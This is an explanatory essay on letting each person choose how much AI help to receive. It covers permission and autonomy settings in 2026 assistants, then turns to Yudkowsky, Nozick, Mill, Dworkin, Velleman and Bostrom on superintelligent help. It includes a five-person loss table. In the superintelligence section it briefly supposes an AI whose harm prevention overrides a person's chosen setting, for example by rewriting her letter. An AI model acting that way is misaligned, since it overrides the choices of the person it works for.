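# Letting each person choose how much AI help to receive

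## What does it mean to choose how much an AI helps you?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, write text and, increasingly, act in a person's email, calendar and other accounts. People differ in how much help they want from these programs, and one person may want a lot of help in one part of her life and none in another. A government or a company could decide the amount with one rule for everybody, or each person could decide for herself.

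Ruth, a hypothetical user, chooses a different amount of help for each of three tasks. On Monday she gives an assistant her payslips and receipts, lets it fill in and file her tax return, and only glances at the total. On Wednesday she studies Spanish and asks only for hints, because being given the finished sentence wouldn't make her any better at writing the next one. On Sunday she writes to her two grown children without any help, even with spelling, though the assistant might well write a better letter.

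A person's *setting* is the amount and kind of AI help they have chosen, which may differ from one area of life to another. Ruth would have trouble describing hers in a survey that asked only whether she wants AI help, yes or no.

### The parts of a setting

A setting has four parts. One is the area of life it covers. Ruth's areas are taxes, Spanish and family letters. Areas can overlap. A letter to her son about a loan involves both family and money, so she may have to say which rule applies.

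Another is who starts the help. Ruth opens the assistant on Monday because she wants to get the return out of the way. An assistant could instead start by itself, by flagging in February that a deadline is near. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) describe a case in between. In August 2026 the company let paying users of its assistant ChatGPT set up tasks that run whenever a new email arrives. The person asks once, in general terms, and after that each email starts the work.

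A person can also choose how much the AI does, from giving a hint to writing a draft to finishing the whole task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts AI agents, programs that can take actions such as browsing the web or running code, into five levels according to the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper compares the levels using the same model, tools and task, which is to help someone understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report when she clicks. A collaborator edits a plan the agent has drafted and divides the work, perhaps giving the agent the reading and keeping the data analysis. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and results, but may have no way to take over or edit the work directly.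 Approvers and observers have even less to do.

The same program, with the same abilities, can give very different amounts of help. Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers let it operate without its user, and conclude that designers can choose it separately from the agent's capability. They also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can act on. An agent that can only call a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools may check with its user often. They write for developers, but a personal setting lets the person being helped make the same decision.

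The remaining part is how easily the person can change her mind. Late on Wednesday, Ruth is tired and wants the finished translation. If she can get it with one click, her hints-only rule lasts about as long as she feels like keeping it. The same rule is much stricter if changing it takes a day's notice or her sister's consent.

Most people will never choose a setting for most areas, so the assistant needs a *default*, the setting that applies when a person has made no choice. Under *opt-in*, people get help only if they ask for it, while under *opt-out* they get it unless they refuse. Both can offer the same options, but a person who never chooses gets no help under opt-in and full help under opt-out.

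The main alternative to personal settings is a *common limit*, which is one rule for everyone on what AI will and will not do. For example, assistants might be allowed to give hints about a foreign language but never a full translation. Ruth might not notice this rule on a Wednesday, but a tourist with a fever in a Madrid pharmacy would. A common limit has advantages, including simplicity, but also obvious drawbacks.

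*Fixed protections* are what AI does or prevents for everyone, whatever their personal settings. They can coexist with those settings without replacing them. If AI assistants warned every user who received a forged letter from the tax office, including users who had refused all other help, that warning would be a fixed protection.

### Means, ends and protection

People use the word "help" for at least three things, and Ruth might want a lot of one and none of another. One is help with reaching a goal, such as the tax return. Ruth already wanted to pay what she owes and no more, and the assistant helps her do that. Another is help with choosing goals, such as advice on whether to learn Spanish at all, or whether to spend the refund on the roof or on a visit to her daughter. The third is protection from harm. When the assistant blocks the forged letter, Ruth keeps her savings, but she gets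 no closer to any of her goals and doesn't gain a new one.

Treating these as the same leads to misreadings of what a refusal covers. Ruth's refusal on Sunday is about the letter, and it would be strange to take it as also refusing any warning that the photo she is attaching carries a virus. Similarly, someone can accept help with every means of reaching their goals, as many people do from their accountant, and want no advice about which goals to have.

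The line between means and ends isn't always clear, though, because a person who hands over enough of a task also hands over part of deciding what the task is. In Feng and colleagues' example of the agent levels, the collaborator keeps the job of forming hypotheses, while the consultant receives a plan in which the agent also formulates the research questions. She can object to those questions, but she is now reacting to the agent's proposal for what is worth finding out.

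### What assistants let people set in late 2026

Many of the controls in the AI assistants on sale at the end of 2026 have little to do with the amount of help. For example, the controls in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* let a user turn warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji use up or down without changing the assistant's capabilities, so ChatGPT will still write a whole letter when it is set to be less warm.

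Study mode comes closest to Ruth's Wednesday. When a user switches it on, ChatGPT asks what they already know, explains in steps and checks their understanding, instead of supplying the answer as it otherwise tends to. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT may still give a direct answer, and on a desktop browser the user can leave the mode by pressing Backspace. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, used to offer a similar Learning style in a menu. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* describes a change that makes it an add-on users must find in a directory, install and activate. With both companies, a person who prefers hints has to opt in to them.

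Proactive assistants have made it matter who starts the help. OpenAI introduced its proactive assistants, called dots, in September 2026 and later promised in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they "find ways to help before you ask." In one example, a dot finds a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. The owner would probably say yes, but the small goal of getting $300 back came from the dot. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what a dot may do on its own, can pause it at any time, and must be at least 18 on the personal plans.

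The most detailed controls concern permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for connected apps:

- ask before reading anything or making any change;
- read freely, but ask before changes;
- take low-risk actions without asking;
- take all supported actions without asking.

A user can pick a general default and then a different level for a particular account, so Ruth could be strict about her email and relaxed about her calendar. This is roughly a setting by area. But these levels govern what ChatGPT may do in her accounts, and have little effect on how much of her thinking it does for her. If she chose "Always ask", she could still paste in her children's last letter and get a complete reply to copy out.

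Defaults differ from one company to the next. Mistral AI's agent, Work, waits for approval before it creates, changes, sends or deletes anything in an outside system, an approach that Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* calls delegation with supervision. xAI's Grok Bot takes most actions without asking, and xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains how users can add "Ask first" rules for the ones they want to see. Defaults for access to private data can be more cautious than those for the rest of a feature. In mid-2026, ChatGPT's Pulse feature did overnight research for Pro subscribers without being prompted, but left email and calendar access off until the user opted in (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*).

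Defaults also change over time. In March 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, asked by default for approval of every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described that default as deliberately conservative. By late November, new sessions in recent versions normally started in auto mode, where a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, programmers who had saved a different starting mode keep it, though on several plans the software asks them once whether they want to switch.

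Some limits apply whatever the user chooses. A saved approval in ChatGPT doesn't override OpenAI's safety protections. On some websites, Claude needs approval for every action, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*. Claude Code has a list of actions that no mode approves automatically, though users in the most permissive mode can turn off the prompt for dangerous deletion commands. These limits are the closest current products come to fixed protections, but they mostly guard against the assistant's own mistakes, so they protect against much less than harm in general.

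OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, the index of help articles for the product, had more than a hundred titles in November 2026. None mentions an overall level of help, a level for each area of life, or a way for an adult to restrict her own later choices. If an assistant only responds when asked, Ruth can simply not ask about her letters. With a dot connected to her email, she would have to withhold the account or write an instruction that might not work. Other people can set limits that the user can't easily change. A parent can schedule study hours that a teenager cannot change from within a conversation, and some universities can require study mode, in which case, OpenAI explains, the switch does not appear. In large firms, dots have been available by default since November 18 unless an administrator opts out, so the employer decides whether to opt out, although each employee still creates her own dot.

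The developer decides which settings exist. OpenAI planned to merge ChatGPT's conversational mode with its task-oriented one in December 2026, and some early users of the merged version were unhappy. One of them, in TechRadar's *Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone*, complained of constant offers beginning "would you like me to." Such complaints show that a product change can alter whether the person or the AI starts the help, even when the person changes no settings, though a few Reddit posts are weak evidence about users in general.

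### When an AI could do nearly everything

All of that concerns today's assistants, whose limits often determine how much they can help us. They make mistakes, lack access, and can't lift a box. Ruth does much for herself because no program could do it well enough. That would change with a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. If one worked for Ruth, it could manage her money and her health, choose her a career, find her friends she would like, and write letters her children would treasure. She would still do things herself only if somebody had decided to leave them to her.

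Every part of a setting gets harder under that assumption. The setting would have to cover every area of life. An AI that could predict Ruth's needs before she felt them would have to deliberately hold back until she asked for help. There would also be less difference between giving a hint and doing the whole task, because a hint from an AI that knows exactly how she will react may determine what she does next as surely as an instruction. Protection from harm could expand until it overrode the rest of the setting. A clumsy letter can hurt a family, so an AI charged with preventing every harm would have grounds to rewrite it.

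If a very able agent can work at a low level of autonomy, a superintelligence could in principle give Ruth hints on Wednesday and leave her alone on Sunday. But Feng and colleagues had in mind agents whose designers can decide how they behave, and nobody knows whether designers could do that with a superintelligence. The question of personal settings only arises if they could.

Even if it would, it is still unclear whether Ruth should have the choice at all, or whether a common limit would serve her and her neighbors better. If the AI would step in whenever something went badly wrong, it is also unclear what her refusal means. She may misjudge how much help is good for her, which experiments with today's assistants can partly test. Years of living with or without help may also have shaped what she now says she wants. Should she be able to decide on Sunday that the AI must refuse help she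 asks for on Wednesday? Somebody has to choose for children and for adults who cannot choose. One person's refusal may also put others at a disadvantage. If Ruth ran a business and her rivals accepted every kind of help, she might have to accept it too in order to compete, and any measure that protected her from that pressure could deny help to people who need it. Someone must also pick a default for people who never choose, and decide which protections nobody can switch off.

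## Why let each person choose instead of setting one limit for everyone?

A single limit on translation for everyone would fail the tourist in the Madrid pharmacy, so anyone who wants such a limit has to explain what it is for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and essayist, gave one of the more careful explanations in *Free to Optimize* (2009). He worried that even help from a well-meaning superintelligence could leave people with little say in how their lives turn out.

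### The $250 gift

In his example, an AI's goal is for Ruth to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750 without help, so it gives her $250. She then earns exactly $999,750, as predicted.

Ruth could reasonably claim to have made 99.975% of the money herself. Yudkowsky contrasts this with another view. If Ruth had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given her the full million. She would have ended up with the same bank balance whether she worked hard or not, so every dollar she earned only replaced one the AI would have given her.

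If the AI instead gives her $1,000,000 outright and leaves the rest to her, she still earns $999,750 and ends up with $1,999,750. This gift is 4,000 times larger than the $250 top-up, but Yudkowsky thinks it constrains her less, because every dollar she earns now makes her a dollar richer. With the top-up, she would end up with $1,000,000 whether she earned nothing or the full million. If she took a year off work and the AI saw it coming, she would lose a year's pay under the flat gift but nothing under the top-up.

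One objection is that the AI gives Ruth $250 and then leaves, so if she quit the next morning, she would have $250 and no million. Yudkowsky answers that the AI chose $250 because it foresaw that she would work, and that a Ruth who was going to quit would have received a different sum. He compares this to Newcomb's problem, in which a very good predictor has put a fortune in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one behind. People who would take only the closed box will tend to accept his reasoning about the $250, while others may find the gift harmless.

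Oddly, Yudkowsky's argument means he would also object to the flat million if the AI gave it because it had calculated that Ruth would then have exactly $1,999,750, the total it was aiming for. The money and everything Ruth sees would be the same. He imagines an opponent complaining that this makes Ruth's interests depend on how the AI reached its decision as well as on what it did. He replies that people sometimes care only about a result and sometimes about how they get there. He wouldn't mind who cured cancer, but he wants to steer his own life, and he wouldn't be doing that if someone else steered it to the same place.

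A commenter on the essay objected that Ruth's life would still depend on whether she worked, even if she ended up with the same amount of money. She could earn a fortune and receive a little from the AI, or stay idle and receive the whole fortune as a gift. That seems right about money, and it limits what the example can prove. It would be much worse if the AI also adjusted her health, friendships and reputation toward some target, because very little would then depend on her.

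### A better world with no exceptions

Yudkowsky's solution borrows from the law. Courts follow earlier decisions, even imperfect ones, so that people can predict how they will rule and plan accordingly. Gravity is even more predictable because it has no exceptions, so engineers could learn how it works and build airplanes that fly. A superintelligence could similarly give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and then leave them to do what they can within those rules. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he had already said he would like to change the rule that people age, weaken and die.

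This amounts to a generous common limit. Everyone gets the better rules, and nobody gets extra personal help, however unlucky they are. Yudkowsky offered it cautiously, as a plan that any alternative should at least match. He also worried that people who can count on help stop trying, a problem that would be severe with an AI that always rescued them.

His readers disagreed about the idea. One compared it to welfare payments, and much preferred a fixed sum for a fixed number of weeks to an official deciding how much money would be good for each claimant. Another wanted to be able to drop out of the game for a rest, and asked for "fundamental choices, not choices within a scheme the FAI [friendly AI] dreams up". The second reader has a point, because if the rules made languages hard for everyone, people with no interest in grammar would have to study it for the benefit of those who enjoy it.

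Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares agrees with the view, which he often hears, that a life without problems would be terrible. In *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* (2023), he writes that an AI could easily destroy the value of the future by solving everyone's problems and giving people everything they ask for. He guesses that a good future would leave people real decisions with real consequences, including the chance to fail, but would also end a lot of senseless death and keep people from losing everything through a moment's bad judgment. Soares doesn't say who should decide how hard life is. He opposes giving everyone whatever they ask for, but he doesn't propose a single level of difficulty for everyone either.

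One of his commenters proposed that the AI should think like a game developer. It would learn each person's goals, and how difficult they want those goals to be, from what they say and do. It would then adjust the world so that they can reach any goal with an amount of effort that leaves them satisfied. Ruth, for example, might have to work hard to learn Spanish but get her taxes done without effort.

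The AI chooses this setting, even though it looks personal, which brings back the problem with the $250. If Ruth were going to try less hard, the AI could make Spanish easier, so her success would be assured before she opened the book. She avoids this if she picks the difficulty herself and the AI sticks to it whatever happens. On Wednesdays, her hints-only rule would then work like a small law of nature. Yudkowsky's argument is about help that adapts to a forecast of how she will do, so it counts heavily against the game developer but hardly at all against a setting that Ruth chose and the AI follows.

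A different argument for a common limit does apply to Ruth's setting, because she can change it. In *Devil's Offers* (2008), which MinibearRex (2013) reposted in summary on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky warned about a civilization that constantly offers people tempting ways to harm themselves, such as customized drugs or an escape into permanent virtual reality. One failure of resolve in a lifetime could leave someone addicted forever. An option can also do harm when people refuse it. In *Harmful Options* he imagines a computer game with an easy way through that is always in view, and suspects it would spoil the fun even for players who never take it. Ruth can always get the finished translation with one click. A common limit would remove that option, which she can't do just by resolving not to use it.

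A single limit would remove AI help for everyone, though, including people who need it. Another of Soares's commenters separated the problems we want solved from the problems we enjoy solving, and thought no sane person would refuse to press a button that ended cancer. Many tasks are less clear-cut because people do them for different reasons. Ruth studies Spanish to get better at it, while the tourist just needs the right medicine.

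### People want different lives

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case for letting people decide such things for themselves. Mill argued that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. He thought that people need different conditions to flourish, and that an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone who might interfere. He also thought that people develop their judgment by using it, as they do their muscles, and that they can't do this if somebody else decides for them.

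Mill's point about knowledge assumes that the person interfering knows less than the person choosing. It is strong against a government or company today, because no legislator knows why Ruth wants to misspell words in letters to her children. But a superintelligence might know Ruth much better than she knows herself. And people don't always know themselves well. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked that even one person, with nobody to disagree with, can find it hard to imagine a utopia. Mill's case against interference by a superintelligence would have to rest more on the value of exercising one's judgment and on the wrong of overriding it.

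In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick discusses how people with very different ideals could share a society. He lists Elizabeth Taylor, Bertrand Russell, Picasso, the Buddha and several dozen others, adds the reader and the reader's parents, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He finds the idea unbelievable and instead proposes a framework in which people may found any sort of community they like, join the ones that suit them and leave when they want to.

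Communities in this framework can be very strict with their members. The Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), a chapter on Nozick from a free-market think tank, gives the example of the Amish, who do without electricity although most outsiders think it makes life better. As long as members are free to leave, outsiders have no basis for stopping them. A village could likewise agree to refuse nearly all AI help, while Ruth lived next door and used AI to file her taxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* points out that Nozick tends to assume, for no good reason, that people will seek out communities of people like themselves. Personal settings would go further than community rules by letting two people in the same house make opposite choices.

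Nozick had a second argument, which doesn't depend on people being different. Even if one way of life were best for everyone, he thought, we wouldn't know what it was, and the best way to find out would be to let people try many and abandon the failures. He asks us to imagine cavemen designing the best possible society for all time. Our position may be no better than theirs. Anyone setting a permanent common limit on AI help in 2026 would have only a few years' experience to draw on. This is a good reason to avoid a permanent limit but a weaker reason to avoid a temporary one, particularly if some experiments with AI help would be hard to undo.

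Nozick's moral argument is that people have rights, and others may not use them as instruments. If a lawmaker denied Ruth a translation so that learning languages would survive as a human achievement, she could fairly ask why her Wednesday evenings should serve that purpose. Nozick distinguished "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern of life, from "missionary" utopians, who try to persuade everyone but won't force them. His framework allows missionaries, so someone who believes that a life with little AI help is best may live that way, praise it, and found a village based on it.

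In a 1978 essay, Nozick noted that around 6% of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz, a socialist community that anyone could decline to join. He speculated that socialists want to impose their ideal by force because they sense that too few people would volunteer for it. Someone could suspect the same of people who advocate a strict common limit on AI help. The advocates could answer that low numbers prove little when the alternative is addictive, because some people who don't volunteer might want a life with little help but keep giving in.

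Nozick's framework also relies on rules that apply to everybody, because someone has to stop communities from capturing members or attacking their neighbors. Personal settings likewise need some fixed protections, though the comparison doesn't settle which ones. Most of all, the framework depends on people being able to leave. Yudkowsky's addict cannot leave, so that freedom does little to help in the cases he feared.

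### What everyone would agree on

In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky suggested how a superintelligence might separate the questions that need one answer from those it should leave to each person. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his *volition*, which is what he would choose if he knew better. *Coherent extrapolated volition* applies the same idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together." Then it would act on those wishes where they agree.

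Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses pizza to explain why an AI should act only where people would agree. However much they learned and thought, nearly all people would presumably still object to an AI turning them into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the paperclips and leave the toppings to them. The entry also describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One sensible way to help this person is to let them pick their own topping and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It would be less helpful to give a vegetarian pepperoni just because it would taste best to them.

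Yudkowsky wanted agreement to depend on how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to require less agreement for preventing something than for steering everyone toward one particular future. A ban on some disastrous kind of help might get enough agreement, but a rule that everyone must learn irregular verbs unaided almost certainly wouldn't. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, has observed that people agree much more on what they don't want, such as illness and poverty, than on what they do want. That is one person's impression, but if he is right, extrapolated wishes would probably support a set of fixed protections and let each person choose how much help to receive beyond them. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want a small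 set of background rules and no AI perfecting every detail of their lives.

The proposal supports free choice less than the pizza example suggests, because it is about what people would want after much more thought. The setting Ruth actually picks would have some influence, but what a wiser Ruth would want could override it. Yudkowsky doesn't allow humans to override each other's choices this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, because people judge each other's real wishes badly and enjoy meddling too much. But Yudkowsky didn't extend this rule to a being that can grant any wish. He saw little moral difference between killing Fred with a bullet and granting, after due warning, a wish that kills him.

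Yudkowsky also refused to begin with an AI that gives each individual their own wish. Its programmers would have to define who counts as an individual and what happens when wishes conflict, and nobody could correct their mistakes later. He thought humanity might still end up with individual choice, since a collective process could decide to hand everything over to individuals, but he saw no way to return from individual choice to a collective process.

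In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky called himself strongly individualistic and hoped that a superintelligence would set up better rules and then fade into the background. But he thought programmers had no right to build that hope into an AI. The economist Robin Hanson objected that a preference for an elaborate procedure is still a preference, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that dividing a pie into fair shares is different from grabbing all of it.

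Hanson's objection also applies to personal settings. "Let everyone choose" is itself one rule for everyone, and people who believe that some kinds of help degrade us all won't think it neutral. But they can still refuse that help under this rule, whereas a common limit prevents people from getting help they want.

Nobody can compute extrapolated volition today, and according to Arbital it is much too hard a target for a first superintelligence. For now, anyone designing rules for AI assistants has to work with the choices people actually make.

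### A model with five people

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the quality of those choices. On a scale from 0 to 15, the best levels of AI help for five people are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the level she gets and her best level, so being off by 4 is four times as bad as being off by 2.

Under one rule, everyone gets level 5 of AI help. Under free choice, people pick their own level but make mistakes. They might all miss the right level by 2, some too high and some too low, or all take 3 too much. A cap of 8 allows any choice up to 8, so people who would have taken 10 or 12 get 8.

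| Best level | Everyone gets 5 | Free choice, each errs by 2 | Free choice, each takes 3 too much | Each takes 3 too much, cap of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 | 16 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| **Average** | **8** | **4** | **9** | **5.8** |

Level 5 is the best single level for this group, but it still gives an average loss of 8 because people's best levels differ. If the rule-maker misjudged the group and picked 7, the average loss would rise to 12. When people choose for themselves and miss their best level by 2, the average loss is half that of level 5. When they take 3 too much, it is slightly higher than that of level 5. The two are equal when everyone misses by about 2.8, but that figure depends on how much people differ. If their best levels were 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6, giving everyone level 5 would produce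 an average loss of only 0.5, and people would have to choose very accurately to do better.

A cap is useful only if people tend to take too much help. When they do, a cap of 8 reduces the average loss from 9 to 5.8, and if people chose perfectly, it would cause an average loss of only 0.2. But if the same people took too little help, the cap would have no effect, since even the person who needs 9 would ask for less than 8. They would need encouragement to use more. The cap also does nothing for the three people with the lowest best levels, who still take 3 too much and lose 9 each. A lower cap would reach more of them, but it would leave the people who need the most help with too little.

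A fixed level is a harsh form of shared limit because it forces help on people who want less. If 5 were only a maximum and people chose correctly below it, the average loss would be 4. Using plain distances instead of squared ones would change the size of the gaps between the four rules in the table, but not their order. Free choice with errors of 2 would still do best, and free choice with 3 too much would still do worst.

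So the case for personal settings depends on how badly people misjudge the help they need, compared with how much those needs differ, and on whether they tend to take too much or too little. It also depends on how one person's choice affects others, which the model leaves out because it calculates each person's loss only from her own level of help. If the person who takes 12 then wins the promotion that the person on 4 was hoping for, the table doesn't include that loss.

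## Does declining help mean anything when rescue is always available?

The table assumes that a person who chooses level 1 can live at level 1, but she knows the higher levels are still available. Suppose Ruth goes walking in the mountains, knowing that a superintelligence would carry her home as soon as she got into trouble. She might set out late, take a thin jacket and leave the map in the car. These would be reasonable decisions if rescue were certain, but after a few years she would be worse at reading maps and clouds.

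Even if the AI never has to rescue her, her belief that it would is enough to remove the pressure to look after herself. This is one version of Yudkowsky's worry that people who can count on help stop trying. Refusing help before she sets out doesn't bring the pressure back if she knows the AI would still come when she shouted.

Some of this loss is easy to accept. Few people would cut the number of ambulances to make everyone more careful on ladders. But Ruth may have gone to the mountains partly to rely on herself, and in that case she has lost something by having the option of rescue, even if she never uses it.

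### How an unused option can do harm

Standard economics assumes that an extra option can't make you worse off. According to Pomona College's course notes *Dworkin on Choice*, the usual reasoning is that you can leave the option if you don't want it and will be better off if you do. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin rejected this view in a 1982 essay, reprinted as *Is more choice better than less?* (1988).

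Stanners (2017), in *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension*, finds seven kinds of harm in Dworkin's essay that can come from having options. The simplest is the effort of comparing them. Options can also attract threats, as when robbers threaten a bank teller because he knows the combination to the safe. And they can make people answerable for things they once had no choice about. Before prenatal tests and legal abortion, nobody chose whether to have a child with Down's syndrome. Now other people may treat it as the parents' decision and judge them for it.

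Dworkin also discussed blood donors. Richard Titmuss, a social researcher, had claimed that people find it harder to give blood altruistically once they can sell it, and one explanation is that a gift seems unnecessary when hospitals can buy the same thing. Stanners objects that people can still give selflessly when payment is available. They can, but someone who gave because patients would otherwise go without has lost her reason for giving.

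Velleman (1992), in *Against the Right to Die*, applied Dworkin's idea to euthanasia. He thought doctors should help some patients to die, but he doubted that patients should have a legal right to that help. He argued that the right would harm many patients even if they always chose what was best for them, so his argument does not rely on the usual objection that some would choose death by mistake.

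He argues that an offer takes something away. If nobody invites you to a dinner party, you are absent by default. Once you are invited, you can stay away only by refusing. You might go because refusing would be awkward, and still wish that nobody had asked you.

Similarly, a patient with a right to die stays alive by choice. His relatives may be exhausted and short of money, and he can guess that they sometimes wonder why he chooses to live, even if they never say so. If he can't justify his decision to them, he may lose their respect and company, which may be most of what makes his life worth living. He might then reasonably choose to die, although he would have been best off if he had never had the option.

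An offer of help can also imply that the person needs it. In Velleman's example, a teacher offers extra lessons to a student who was doing fine, and the offer may shake her confidence so badly that she soon needs them. Asking her first whether she wants such offers doesn't avoid the problem, because the question implies the same thing.

This last point is a problem for personal settings, which consist largely of such questions. If an assistant asks Ruth whether she wants help with letters to her children, she may start to wonder what is wrong with her letters. An opt-in system that never raises the subject would be better for her than one that keeps asking. That could work for today's assistants, but it would work less well for a superintelligence. Everyone would know what it could do, so they would know Ruth could ask for its help, and Velleman thought much of the harm comes from other people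 seeing that you have a choice.

The harm in Velleman's example is so large because the patient's relatives bear some of the burden of his decision and because, Velleman thinks, our culture has little respect for dependent lives. Ruth's spelling mistakes don't burden her children. If they ask why she didn't let the AI write to them, she can explain in one sentence.

*Do we have too much choice?* (Schmidt, 2025) argues that societies should keep expanding choice far beyond what well-off people in rich countries have now, because people change more than they expect to and so benefit from keeping options open, and because they learn from watching others live differently. It also cites the philosopher Thomas Hurka's argument that people can exercise agency only if they have something to reject. Ruth's letter is the best she could do on her own, and now that AI help is available, it is also a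 letter she decided to write herself, so her children may value it more.

Schmidt's argument is about how much choice people have now or will have in the near future. He accepts that if people could already do or be nearly anything imaginable, another hundred options might add nothing. A superintelligence would offer roughly that much choice, so his argument supports adding options to today's assistants much better than it supports unlimited help.

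### A climber, a novelist and a medical researcher

Suppose a superintelligence can finish any job on request. A climber is halfway up a mountain, a novelist is halfway through a book, and a medical researcher is ten years from curing a disease. Before the superintelligence existed, none of them had to explain why they were doing the work themselves, because there was no other way to get it done. Now anyone can ask why they don't have it finished tonight.

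The climber can easily justify declining help because she wants to climb the mountain herself. If the AI put her on the summit, she would have the view but not the climb, which is what she values. The AI can't achieve that goal for her, so she gives up nothing by declining its help. Her refusal also does little harm to anyone else, as long as nobody needs her to reach the top.

The researcher's choice is much harder to justify. Suppose the disease kills 1,000 people a year. If she turns down the AI and nobody else asks it for the cure, 10,000 people will die while she works. Before the AI, those deaths would have been nobody's fault, because she was working as fast as she could. Now she has chosen the delay, and she is responsible for it in the same way that the parents in Dworkin's example became responsible for something that used to be chance. It would be outrageous to ask patients to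 die so that she can do the work herself, even if she loves it.

She could reply that someone else will surely ask the AI, so the patients will get their cure tonight and her refusal will harm nobody. But then her research is no longer needed to cure anyone. She can carry on for its own sake, as people work on a chess problem with the solution printed on the back page, but the work has lost its original purpose. If nobody else asks, patients suffer because of her refusal.

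People can test which kind of goal they have by imagining that the result arrived overnight without any work. The climber would be annoyed to wake up on the summit, but the researcher ought to be delighted to hear that the disease was gone. If she also felt a little disappointed, she partly wanted the search itself or the credit for the discovery. Wanting those things isn't shameful, but it doesn't justify making patients wait.

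The novelist has two goals. She wants to work out what she thinks about her dead father, which the AI can't do for her by handing her 300 pages. She also wants readers to have the best possible book about a father, and the AI might write a better one than she can. Readers still lose little if she refuses its help, because they can ask the AI for a book of their own.

The novelist may have more trouble with her publisher. Velleman borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining. A union leader who can't persuade his members to accept a pay cut is a stronger negotiator, because the employer knows he has no cut to offer. If the members authorize one, he may have to offer it to get a contract. Similarly, when the publisher wanted the book by Christmas, the novelist used to be able to say truthfully that nobody could write it that fast. Now the publisher knows she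 could deliver it tomorrow. Even if she never uses that option, her position is weaker, because the date depends on how much the publisher cares about her reasons for being slow.

### When nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a future in which superintelligence has arrived safely and no practical purpose requires human effort any more. Everyone is in the researcher's position, and the patients have already been cured. He asks what people would then have to live for.

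According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom separates two problems. He considers the first, the loss of paid work, relatively superficial. People could learn to live for nature, conversation, sport and art, and children and retired people already live without jobs. The deeper problem is that even self-improvement would no longer take effort. Tiny robots could keep Ruth fit while she slept, and an AI could edit Spanish directly into her brain, so she could no longer say that she studies on Wednesdays because there is no other way to learn it.

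Bostrom thinks such a life could still be very good. It could contain more pleasure and beauty than any life today, and people could have what he calls artificial purpose, meaning tasks designed to give them something worth striving for. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one version in which person A promises to be sad unless person B climbs Everest, so B's climb makes a difference to someone. Alexander finds this gimmicky and thinks a sports competition that a whole community cares about would be more natural.

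The promise seems hollow because A created the need only so that B could meet it. Some needs that an AI can't meet arise on their own. One of Bostrom's examples is a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Ruth's daughter, likewise, wants a letter from her mother. The letter is a result, but it has to come from Ruth, and a better one from an AI wouldn't do. Ruth would also still be needed on Sundays, however capable the AI became. This matters for the argument about results because some results would still depend on a particular person even if there were a superintelligence.

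It is less clear whether such things are enough for a meaningful life. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a life has meaning only if it produces something of value, and Bostrom accepts that people in his utopia would mostly fail that test. He suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible but incomplete, since Bostrom doesn't defend his theory against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Without that, we can't tell whether a person who declines help to feel useful is protecting something important or giving up a better life for very little.

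Bayesian Investor's *Book review* objects that Bostrom caters too much to the values of present-day academics in rich Western societies. Some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and the reviewer thinks this is a better answer than the ones Bostrom develops. People who lived for millions of years might stop minding that nobody needed them, but that doesn't help anyone who minds now.

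Astral Codex Ten also doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could read a lifter's genes, prescribe the perfect program and correctly predict what she would lift in two years, the winner would be whoever missed the fewest sessions. This is a serious problem for competitions, but less of one for a climber who only wants to get up the mountain, because she still has to climb it even if she knows she will succeed.

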